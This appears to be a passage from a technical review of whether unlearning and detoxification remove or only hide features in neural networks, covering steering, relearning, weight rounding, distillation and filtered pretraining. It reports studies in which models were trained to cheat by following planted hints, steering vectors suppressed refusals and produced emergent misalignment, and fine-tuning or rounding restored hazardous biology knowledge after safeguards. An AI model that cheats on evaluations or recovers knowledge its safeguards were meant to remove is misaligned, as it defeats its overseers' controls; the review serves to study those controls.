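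where $s$ has length one and is at right angles to $v$. If $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$, then $P$ must send $s$ to $u/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The largest factor by which $P$ stretches any vector therefore satisfies

$$\lVert P \rVert \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The bound is 1.15 at a cosine of −0.5, 2.3 at −0.9, and 7.1 at −0.99. Noise and other features that lie along $s$ grow by the same factor. No such map exists at a cosine of −1.

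Training can produce this geometry on its own. In separate runs with a trainable encoder, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Bias restoration doesn't depend on a shared axis, though, since it worked about as well (0.811) when A and B started at right angles.

### When the encoder can change

A trainable encoder has separate weights for A and B, so it can shrink B's vector without changing A's. This can happen even when A and B share an axis and training has to preserve A. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn at the same rate as the decoder, B's vector shrank almost to zero, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501.

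To find the cause, researchers unfroze the encoder in 30 models where they had already suppressed B, then continued training in three ways. The tree probe, which is built from decision trees, is the more flexible of the two probes.

| Further training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe AUROC | Tree probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
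| Other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| Output B only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training only the other outputs weakened B, even though output B was no longer part of the loss. B occurred independently of the other features, so its contribution to the hidden state could only disturb their reconstruction. Under simplifying assumptions, if $v$ is now B's full encoder vector, the loss on the other outputs is

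$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathcal{L}(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^\top H v,$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength, $n$ is 16, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to the hidden state. Shrinking $v$ lowers the loss, except along directions that those outputs ignore. In a language model, a toxic feature may also help to predict ordinary text, which would work against this pressure.

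The tree probe could still detect traces of B, so the failed bias edit reflects a weakening of B, not its complete removal. An edit can also fail because another part of the network changed. In a network with a trainable layer added between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias alone gave a score of only 0.538, while restoring B's output weights as well gave 0.688. This network had scored 0.787 before suppression.

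With a GELU in place of the ReLU, the typical size of output B fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC stayed at 0.851. The output still ranked the inputs as well as before, so there was no drop in AUROC for restoring the bias to reverse.

### Recovering unlearned facts in language models

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used steering to recover facts from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They taught the models about 200 invented authors, then used DPO to make them answer "I don't know" to questions about two of the authors. In Qwen, the score for correct English answers about those two authors fell from 93 to about 3.

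They built the steering vector without using the forgotten facts. They took the model that knew all 200 authors and made a copy of it unlearn a different group. On questions about that group, they computed the average difference between the two models' states at each layer. This difference should represent unlearning in general. They scaled it to length one, giving $g^{(l)}$, and subtracted it from the original unlearned model's state at several consecutive layers:

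$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} - \alpha \lVert h^{(l)} \rVert\, g^{(l)}.$$

Steering recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size recovered much less. A vector computed from English questions also worked for questions in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Steering also recovered facts after gradient ascent and NPO.

These edits were large. In Qwen, $\alpha$ was 0.5 or 0.8, so each step was at least half as long as the state, and in Gemma $\alpha$ reached 1.2. Xiang and colleagues also chose the strength and the number of layers using the forgotten questions, so their results are an upper limit on recovery. But even a large fixed vector is unlikely to contain the answers to 40 questions, especially when it comes from questions about other authors, so the correct answers must have come mostly from the unlearned model.

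Steering might make a model more willing to guess. A retain-only model, taught about only the other 198 authors, would provide the missing baseline. Only recovery beyond that baseline is evidence that the facts survived.

### When the vector supplies the behaviour

Preference training changes general tendencies, which a fixed vector can supply much more easily than specific facts. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and averaged the change in its final-layer state over $N$ prompts:

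$$v^\star = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\mathrm{DPO}}_i - h^{\mathrm{original}}_i\right).$$

Subtracting this vector from the trained model's states nearly restored its pre-DPO behaviour. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models "how to act, not what to believe".

The result is weak evidence that the old mechanism survived, because the vector comes partly from the original model's states and the edit comes after all the layers that could have contained the mechanism. Adding the toxic neuron's value vector after the neuron has the same problem. In a related experiment, Raina and colleagues pushed the original model's states towards preferred answers. This improved alignment scores up to a moderate steering strength, even though the model had no preference training to recover.

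They have better evidence for the narrower claim that DPO moves the final states in a consistent direction. The changes for individual prompts mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change. Their mathematical argument doesn't guarantee this consistency. As *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, the direction favoured by the loss depends on which two tokens it compares, and these differ between examples.

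Steering can also produce unwanted behaviour in an ordinary model. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes vectors optimised to make Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct write one piece of malicious code in response to one prompt. The experiment applied them alongside a second vector that prevents refusals. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used "surveil" in 27 of 100 answers when steered with one of these vectors. It never used the word without steering or with only the anti-refusal vector.

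Pretraining may have taught the model to imitate villains, so the behaviour need not be entirely new. But four such vectors, each optimised for different code, had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37. If several different directions can produce a behaviour, finding one that works after detoxification does not show that it is the one training bypassed.

Steering can also succeed without recreating the states a model normally uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. They compared each steering vector with the change in the model's state when the prompt contained correct examples of the task instead of scrambled ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as this change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When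 scaled down to the size of the change, they did little. Qwen also responded to equally large vectors in several other directions, while Llama was more selective.

Shih and colleagues propose a stricter test that checks whether later computation uses an edited state correctly. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each. Then they changed the internal representation of one state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the main model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the move, the result changed to match. A restored insult feature should likewise produce insults that suit the context, so a vector that only promotes one swear word would fail.

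### Controls on models without the behaviour

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the control that recovery experiments need, although they were studying a behaviour that training had added. A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for reasoning often stops, writes "Wait" and tries another approach. They averaged the model's internal states shortly before these moments and subtracted the average state over all the reasoning text.

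Adding the resulting vector made the reasoning model backtrack more often but never made the base model backtrack, even when the vector was computed from the base model's own states on the same text. The two versions of the vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so both models represented something similar, but only the reasoning model had learned to backtrack in response. The base model's failure to backtrack is good evidence that the vector does not produce the behaviour by itself. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though less than the vector did, so a recovery experiment also needs a noise control.

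The same kind of control can reveal that a vector supplies part of the effect. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) computes the average change in a model's states after training it towards a belief, then adds this change to the model without that training. This shifted answers by at most 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points in three models. If the same vector were used to recover a belief after an attempted removal, only a larger shift would be evidence that the machinery survived.

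In the bird experiment of Jang and colleagues, pretraining may explain why the control recovered too, but the edit itself was also powerful. For each of about 20 bird features, it set the new value to

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\mathrm{unlearned}} + 10\left(h_j^{\mathrm{original}} - h_j^{\mathrm{unlearned}}\right).$$

A feature with a value of 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one would become 20. The original values also came from the same image, so the edit gave the unlearned model information about which features were active in the original. Jang and colleagues measured recovery on images of the forgotten class. Applying the bird values to pictures of cats and trucks would show whether the edit restores recognition or makes the model classify every image as a bird.

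One unlearning method, EU-K, scored 0% after the same edit at every layer tested, which Jang and colleagues classify as deletion. EU-K resets some of the network's layers, which may also delete features from pretraining. But the new layers could represent birds in a way that the old values no longer match, which would also make the edit fail.

### When steering fails

A failed attempt may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer, position or strength. In the backtracking experiment, Ward and colleagues found that vectors worked best at about layer 10 of 32 and when taken from the tokens 8 to 13 positions before the model backtracked. Vectors from the moment of backtracking worked less well, and small steering strengths had little effect.

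Steering too strongly can also fail. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) steered a model to follow the document it was given, which raised the rate at which it did so from 76% to 93% on 100 examples. In a test of more closely spaced strengths, the effect rose to a peak and then collapsed at about twice the best strength. A researcher who tried only a very weak and a very strong vector would have missed the effect.

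Even a wide search for a steering vector can fail to produce a change that another method can. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a search over layers and strengths for a vector that would make a model believe it had received a different request. No setting changed the topic while keeping the answer coherent, but overwriting the model's internal representation of the request did both. Before treating failed steering as evidence of removal, a researcher should therefore check that the same search succeeds on a model whose mechanism is known to be intact, such as the original model with an artificial shift added to its states.

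## Bringing the feature back by fine-tuning

Steering and small edits can fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or direction. Fine-tuning avoids that choice, since gradient descent adjusts all the weights to restore the behaviour. In this test, called relearning, researchers train the model on examples of the lost behaviour, then record how much of it returns and after how many steps.

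Fast recovery during fine-tuning is evidence that a feature was bypassed rather than removed, because a network that still has the feature has less to relearn. In the two-coordinate network with shifted states, raising the toxic neuron's bias by just over 0.1 makes it fire on the triggering input again while still ignoring the harmless one. If training had instead zeroed the neuron's key, changing the bias alone could not restore this behavior. With the bias unchanged, the key's first entry would have to grow from 0 to above 0.56. Fine-tuning can make either change, so recovery alone does little to show whether the feature was removed or bypassed.

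Image classifiers can also appear to recover a class they were never trained on. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, retrained only the final layer of such classifiers, using random vectors instead of real images. They labelled the vectors that the layer classified with the least confidence as the missing class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on images of the missing class rose from zero to an average of 33%. On CIFAR-100, the average reached 47%.

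### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test in which recovery is stronger evidence that the information was never removed. The test needs facts that no one could guess from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. The researcher unlearns all of them, fine-tunes the model on one part, T, and tests it on the rest, V. The fine-tuning data contain nothing about V, so correct answers about V must come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning. The test works if whatever hides V also hides T, because training on T then undoes it for both.

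Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of a model that learned it, and $U$ the unlearning method. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

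Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. Their main results use settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The facts learned in pretraining covered dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and hazardous biology and cybersecurity. For each dataset, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157. They used plain text to unlearn the facts, but four-option multiple-choice questions to fine-tune and test the model.

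Practice with four-option questions can raise a score by itself, so they gave the original model the same fine-tuning and divided by its result:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

Suppose the unlearned model scores 30% before fine-tuning and 72% after it, and the original model scores 80% after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate is then 72/80, or 90%. For pretrained facts, the measured rates were above 88% with every unlearning method. Stronger unlearning did not reduce recovery much. Even when RMU had cut accuracy on other material to 25%, the model still scored well on the event dates after fine-tuning.

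A model that has lost the knowledge entirely would still have a recovery rate above zero, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. In the example, that is a recovery rate of 31%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives (72 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 85%, a better estimate of how much knowledge returned.

The correction matters most for their fourth dataset, invented people with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the original model still knew nearly all of them, complete ignorance would give a rate of just over 31%, so these two methods left little that the test could detect. (The 31.2% is above chance probably because Deeb and Roger reported the best of six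 learning rates and six epochs, which favours lucky guesses.)

Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is superficial and easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining, though they tried only one fine-tuned dataset. Many unlearning benchmarks teach a model about invented authors and then make it forget them. If Deeb and Roger are right, those benchmarks make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained knowledge. This matters for GPT-2 because it acquired its toxicity in pretraining.

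They also checked that the test can detect facts known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays with the later half of its layers frozen, then unlearned some of them with the earlier half frozen, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%, about the same as for birthdays the model was meant to keep (82%). The test could still miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network, because uncovering T would then not help uncover V.

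### Comparing with a model that never learned the target

If the fine-tuning data include the target itself, the researcher needs a control model that never learned the target and has to fine-tune both models identically. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes how to build such a control for invented facts by training a model on the same stream of data with the target facts left out. The control then has the same knowledge of everything else.

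Dehghani and colleagues subtract the control's recovery from the unlearned model's. The table gives the average accuracy on the forgotten class after they retrained the final layer on random vectors. Before retraining, the average was 8% for SalUn on CIFAR-10 and below 4% in every other case.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
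| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

Only Bad Teacher exceeds the control on all three datasets. SalUn looks much worse than the control on CIFAR-10 and better on the other two.

Dehghani and colleagues compare models using a score that also penalises damage to the other classes, and they report the largest excess over the control for any class. The largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive even if the two models are equally recoverable. SCRUB's largest excess on CIFAR-10 was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its average accuracy matched the control's. The average is safer for judging whether a method leaves more behind than retraining does.

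The conclusion also depends on the relearning method and the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, an attack that rebuilds the class from five real images raised SCRUB's accuracy to 59.2% but the control's to only 4.2%. With random vectors, SCRUB had recovered slightly less than the control. *UNO* (2025) fine-tuned image generators on 20 examples for 50 updates and compared them with retrained models. Every unlearned model recovered less than the control on handwritten digits but more on faces.

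Two models can relearn at different speeds and still reach the same final score. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) therefore gives the original, unlearned and retrained models the same examples and schedule, with budgets of 1, 5 and 20 examples per class. It measures the probability of the right answer after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 25 updates and averages it over the 25 updates, with weights of 0.02, 0.10, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.30 for the five measurements. Suppose an unlearned model's probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and the control's are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Both end at 0.8, but the unlearned model averages 0.69 and the control 0.42.

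The benchmark also records the first measurement at which each model reaches a threshold. If a model has not reached it by update 25, the benchmark records "more than 25". Recording 25 instead would make the slowest models look faster than they are.

Results are also hard to compare when models start fine-tuning at different accuracies. A model that rises from 30% to 60% gains more than one that rises from 50% to 65%, but its final accuracy is lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles this by saving checkpoints throughout unlearning and choosing one for each method so that accuracy on the forgotten facts is nearly equal. It then applies Deeb and Roger's attack to these checkpoints and compares their scores on the held-out facts.

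### Leaks and weak attacks

Even a careful split can leak. In an early version of Deeb and Roger's birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning seemed to recover the forgotten information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. The never-taught model is the best protection against such a false alarm, because a leak would raise its score too.

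A model can also answer questions correctly through test-taking skill rather than knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then optimised changes to the models' internal states on 32 questions. These changes were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to complete a sentence without options. They suspect that the changes gave the models general tricks for choosing among options.

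The opposite mistake is to tune too weakly. Some methods, such as RepNoise, are designed to make a model hard to fine-tune on harmful material. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, it became as accurate on the held-out questions as the fine-tuned original model. Testing only one learning rate could have missed this. The sweep has to include the control too, since a rate that works well for one model may work poorly for the other.

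Gradient descent can also fail to restore a feature whose mechanism is intact. On the shifted network's triggering input, the toxic neuron's pre-activation is −0.1. ReLU has zero slope there, so training on this input produces no gradient for the neuron's key or bias, even though a tiny change to either would activate it. GPT-2 uses GELU, which has a nonzero slope at that point, so its inactive neurons do receive a gradient.

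### Recovery from unrelated text

Fine-tuning on unrelated text avoids teaching the model the target. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained two chat models to forget biology and then fine-tuned them on general web text.

| Model and method | Biology accuracy before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
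| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

The table shows results after 1,000 steps, but 100 were usually enough. Much of the original drop came from questions that the models no longer answered. After unlearning with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, the Llama model was right on 57% of the questions it did answer. Fine-tuning on web text may therefore have mostly restored the habit of answering. The knowledge behind the answers probably survived unlearning, since 100 steps of training on general text are unlikely to teach that much biology.

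O'Brien and colleagues provide the missing control, models whose training data was filtered to remove information about biological threats. They fine-tuned these models on Wikipedia text, along with models that had undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change, so the Wikipedia text brought the knowledge back only in models that had once learned it.

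Fine-tuning data can be more or less related to the forgotten material, and *BLUR* (2025), which provides relearning data of graded relevance, reports more recovery when the overlap is greater. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text that shared the syntax of the forgotten passages restored almost all of the lost information after about 24 steps, while text that resembled the test questions worked much less well. A researcher who finds no recovery with one harmless dataset should therefore try another whose sentence structure is closer to that of the forgotten text.

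### Recovery by rounding the weights

Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, and it uses no training data. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that 4-bit versions of unlearned models tended to recover forgotten knowledge, while 8-bit versions behaved much like the full-precision models.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. With $N$ bits, rounding divides the range of the weights into $2^N$ intervals of width

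$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N},$$

and every weight within an interval gets the same value. If the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, the intervals are 0.1 wide at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.46. Both values lie between 0.4 and 0.5, so rounding erases the change. At 8 bits the intervals are about 0.006 wide and the change survives. If this happens to enough weights, the rounded model is nearly the same as a rounded copy of the original.

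Recovery by rounding is unusually strong evidence of hidden knowledge because rounding can't add facts, but interpreting the recovered score requires reference scores. In the 2024 experiments on news articles, the original model scored 63.9 for knowledge of the articles to be forgotten, and 54.4 after 4-bit rounding. A model retrained without the articles scored 33.1. An unlearned model that scores 50 after rounding would therefore have regained about four fifths of the gap between 33.1 and 54.4. Rounding the retrained model too would make the comparison better.

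A model may pass the rounding test only because unlearning moved its weights further. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) trains models so that forgetting holds throughout a wide region of nearby weights. Its models resist 4-bit rounding, but fine-tuning could still move the weights just outside that region and bring back a hidden fact.

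### The same outputs from different weights

Two models can behave alike but relearn at very different speeds. Lee, Foote and colleagues demonstrated this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). One model had learned English and Korean, and a control had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's output probabilities on both languages until the two nearly matched. They also trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the control in the same way, a procedure called distillation.

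They then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and judged each model at each step by its most effective rate. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the control, while the new network learned it about as fast as the control. The same happened when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division. Since the outputs matched before relearning, the difference must come from what the old weights still contained. Rupa and Andy's probe detected the same kind of residue in a model trained to imitate another that had never memorised the secrets.

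Distillation can also work without a control model to copy. Lee, Foote and colleagues first unlearned the skill with an ordinary method, then distilled the result into a new network. In some cases the new network relearned the skill about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well this works depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left its teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, against 1.3% for the best method, and the student distilled from that teacher resisted relearning less well.

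To save computing power, they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ its scale and $\alpha$ the amount of damage. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned one. With a larger $\alpha$, the skill returns more slowly and the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, this method matched retraining on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. Relearning is thus faster when more of the old network survives, as one would expect if the surviving weights were responsible. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the repair was incomplete, and general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average.

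### Pretraining on filtered data

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative Model Unlearning* that retraining a large modern model to provide a reference is usually too expensive. But a few research groups have trained models on filtered text from the start, and these are the closest we have to models of a useful size that truly lack the feature.

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove biological-threat text resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning a filtered model shows how long it should take to learn the material from scratch, so a model that regains the material in a few hundred steps is almost certainly not learning it from scratch.

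The shape of the curve can also reveal a head start. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared medical text filtering with RMU in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The RMU model's loss on medical text dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually. Its starting loss was much higher than theirs, which on its own would have suggested that it knew less. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match an unfiltered model, and one trained without individual medical tokens needed 13 times as many.

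Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and performed gradient ascent on some of them every 50 pretraining steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each one-billion-parameter model needed to match one pretrained on unfiltered data.

| Model | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
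| Document filtering only | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The second row need not contradict the previous study, in which RMU models relearned faster than filtered ones, because here Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained without the medical documents. RMU slowed the learning by half even though that model had little medical knowledge to hide.

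Gradient ascent slowed relearning twentyfold. Some of the slowdown may be because the model knew less medicine, since a filtered corpus still contains scattered medical text and the ascent may have countered what the model learned from it. But token filtering also removes much of that text, and it only doubled the training needed to relearn. Most of the delay probably comes from weights that are harder to train on medicine. A model that relearns no faster than the control may therefore have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold it in weights that are hard to train.

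### From facts to dispositions

A disposition such as toxicity or deception has no independent facts that can be left out of the fine-tuning data and tested afterwards. If a detoxified model is trained on insults about politicians and then insults neighbours too, the old behaviour may have returned, or the model may have generalised from the new examples. Even very broad misbehaviour can be new, since fine-tuning an ordinary model only on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

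He, Jiang and colleagues ran relearning tests on two such dispositions in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026). They trained some models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, and others on insecure code. They then suppressed each behaviour in several ways and tried to revive it by fine-tuning on either the data that had caused it or 6,000 unrelated examples of reasoning.

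In GPT-OSS-20B, the hint turned 70% of the cheating model's correct answers into the planted wrong one. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers reduced this to 5.9%, and PEARL, the paper's own method, reduced it to 2.0%. PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning that often starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. In most settings, it was also better than the other methods at keeping the behaviour from returning. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where ordinary fine-tuning held up better when the model was heavily retrained on cheating.

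These comparisons rank the methods, but they don't show whether any of them removed the disposition. GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint 26% of the time before it was trained to cheat. A model that does so 2% of the time has learned to resist hints, which is different from never having learned to follow them. The relevant control is the original model, trained on the same cheating data. If the suppressed model starts cheating after far fewer examples than the control, it probably kept something from its first training on cheating. Researchers could also retrain both models on one kind of hint, such as a claimed expert opinion, and test them on another, such as leaked grading code.

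Preference-trained models also drift back towards their earlier behaviour in a way that need not involve any one feature. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning tends to return aligned models to their pretrained behaviour, more so in larger models and those with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes their results as showing that more deeply aligned models revert faster. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models revert rapidly however long the first training lasted. Either way, the original behaviour is easy to reach from the trained weights, which fits the feature having been bypassed. But if toxicity returns along with all the other pretrained behaviour, its return is weak evidence about the toxic neurons in particular.

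Fast change during fine-tuning can also be an artefact of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of the effect. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A relearning study of toxicity has the same weakness if its toxic examples are shorter than the harmless ones.

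Tests that add no examples of the behaviour carry over better to dispositions. One is rounding the weights, and GPT-2 is an obvious candidate because DPO barely changed them. Another is training on unrelated text. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found that tuning on harmless data, for example to improve a model's command of a language, can change toxicity in ways that are hard to predict. The researcher should therefore give the original model the same training as a control and see whether its toxicity rises too.

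Li and colleagues pretrained models with and without posts from 4chan, and these could serve as an approximate pair for testing relearning on toxic text itself. The researcher would detoxify both models, fine-tune both on the same toxic text and compare how fast toxicity returns. DPO and ordinary fine-tuning detoxified the model with 4chan data more effectively, so both models would have to start the fine-tuning on toxic text from checkpoints with equal toxicity scores. Even the filtered pretraining text contains some toxicity, so the comparison would understate the effect of having learned the behaviour.

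If the behaviour returns, a different mechanism may be producing it. During fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains the autoencoder latents linked to emergent misalignment in order to prevent it. This works for one pass through the data, but the misalignment emerges with longer training. A detoxified GPT-2 could likewise relearn toxicity without reactivating its old toxic neurons, so the researcher should repeat the firing and ablation tests on the relearned model.

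## How well the tests agree on the same models

When two studies disagree about whether training removed a feature, they may have tested different models. Two large comparisons from 2026 avoid this problem by running several tests on the same models. Both use TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all 200, then apply an unlearning method to make it forget 20 of them. The reference is a retain-only model, fine-tuned on the other 180.

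### Scoring the tests

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) proposed two standards for judging a test of unlearning. A test is *faithful* if it distinguishes models that learned the facts from models that never did. It is *robust* if its result still holds after the model is changed. Rounding the weights adds no knowledge, so it should not change the score. Relearning does add knowledge, but if a model has really forgotten the facts, its score should rise no faster than that of a model trained only on the retained data.

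Lee, Kim and Jo applied these standards to 20 tests, including their own Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which patches an unlearned model's states into the original model. To measure faithfulness, they used 30 one-billion-parameter Llama models that had learned the facts and 30 that had learned similar material without them. A test's faithfulness is its AUROC, here the probability that it gives a higher knowledge score to a randomly chosen model that learned the facts than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

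To measure robustness, they took 150 unlearned models, rounded each to 4 bits and, separately, fine-tuned each on the forgotten facts for one epoch. Let $m$ and $m'$ be a test's scores before and after rounding, and let $\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}$ be the changes in score when the unlearned and retain-only models relearn. Then

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}|}.$$

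If relearning raises the retain-only model's score by 0.1 and the unlearned model's by 0.3, $R$ is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If one score rises and the other falls, $R$ is 0. Robustness is the harmonic mean of the average $Q$ and the average $R$, so it is low if either average is low.

| Test | Faithfulness | Rounding ($Q$) | Relearning ($R$) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS (patching) | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
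| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.879 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.859 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.379 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.721 |
| Representational similarity (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Extraction strength and the truth ratio use only the model's outputs. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete from the answer's opening words, and the truth ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

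UDS came first on both standards, but Lee, Kim and Jo, who ran the comparison, had also designed UDS and rewritten the robustness formulas. Dorna and colleagues had penalised only signs of returning knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo penalise changes in either direction, because rounding can damage a model's writing and so lower a text-overlap score without removing any knowledge. That reason is sensible, but the choice can affect a test's rating. ROUGE on paraphrased answers, a text-overlap score, had an overall rating of 0.72 in the earlier comparison and 0.209 in the new one, although the unlearned models also differed.

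UDS's lead over the logit lens in faithfulness is also small. With 30 models on each side, there are 900 pairs to rank, so one badly misplaced model can lower the AUROC by 0.033. Two such models would be enough to explain UDS's lead, but not the much larger gap between either test and CKA.

CKA does badly because it compares the arrangement of all the states, most of which have nothing to do with the forgotten authors. The score measures how far unlearning has closed the distance between the original model and the retain-only model. If those two models already have a similarity of 0.98, a change of 0.01 for any reason covers half the remaining distance, so even brief fine-tuning can swing the score. Unlearning can also succeed without closing that distance. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the layers of an unlearned image model were not necessarily more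 similar to the retrained model's than the original model's layers were.

A more basic limitation of the faithfulness scores is that none of the 60 models had unlearned anything. The scores show whether a test can distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that lack it, but not whether it can detect knowledge that training has hidden. The truth ratio was almost as faithful as UDS, but its results on unlearned models held up poorly once those models relearned.

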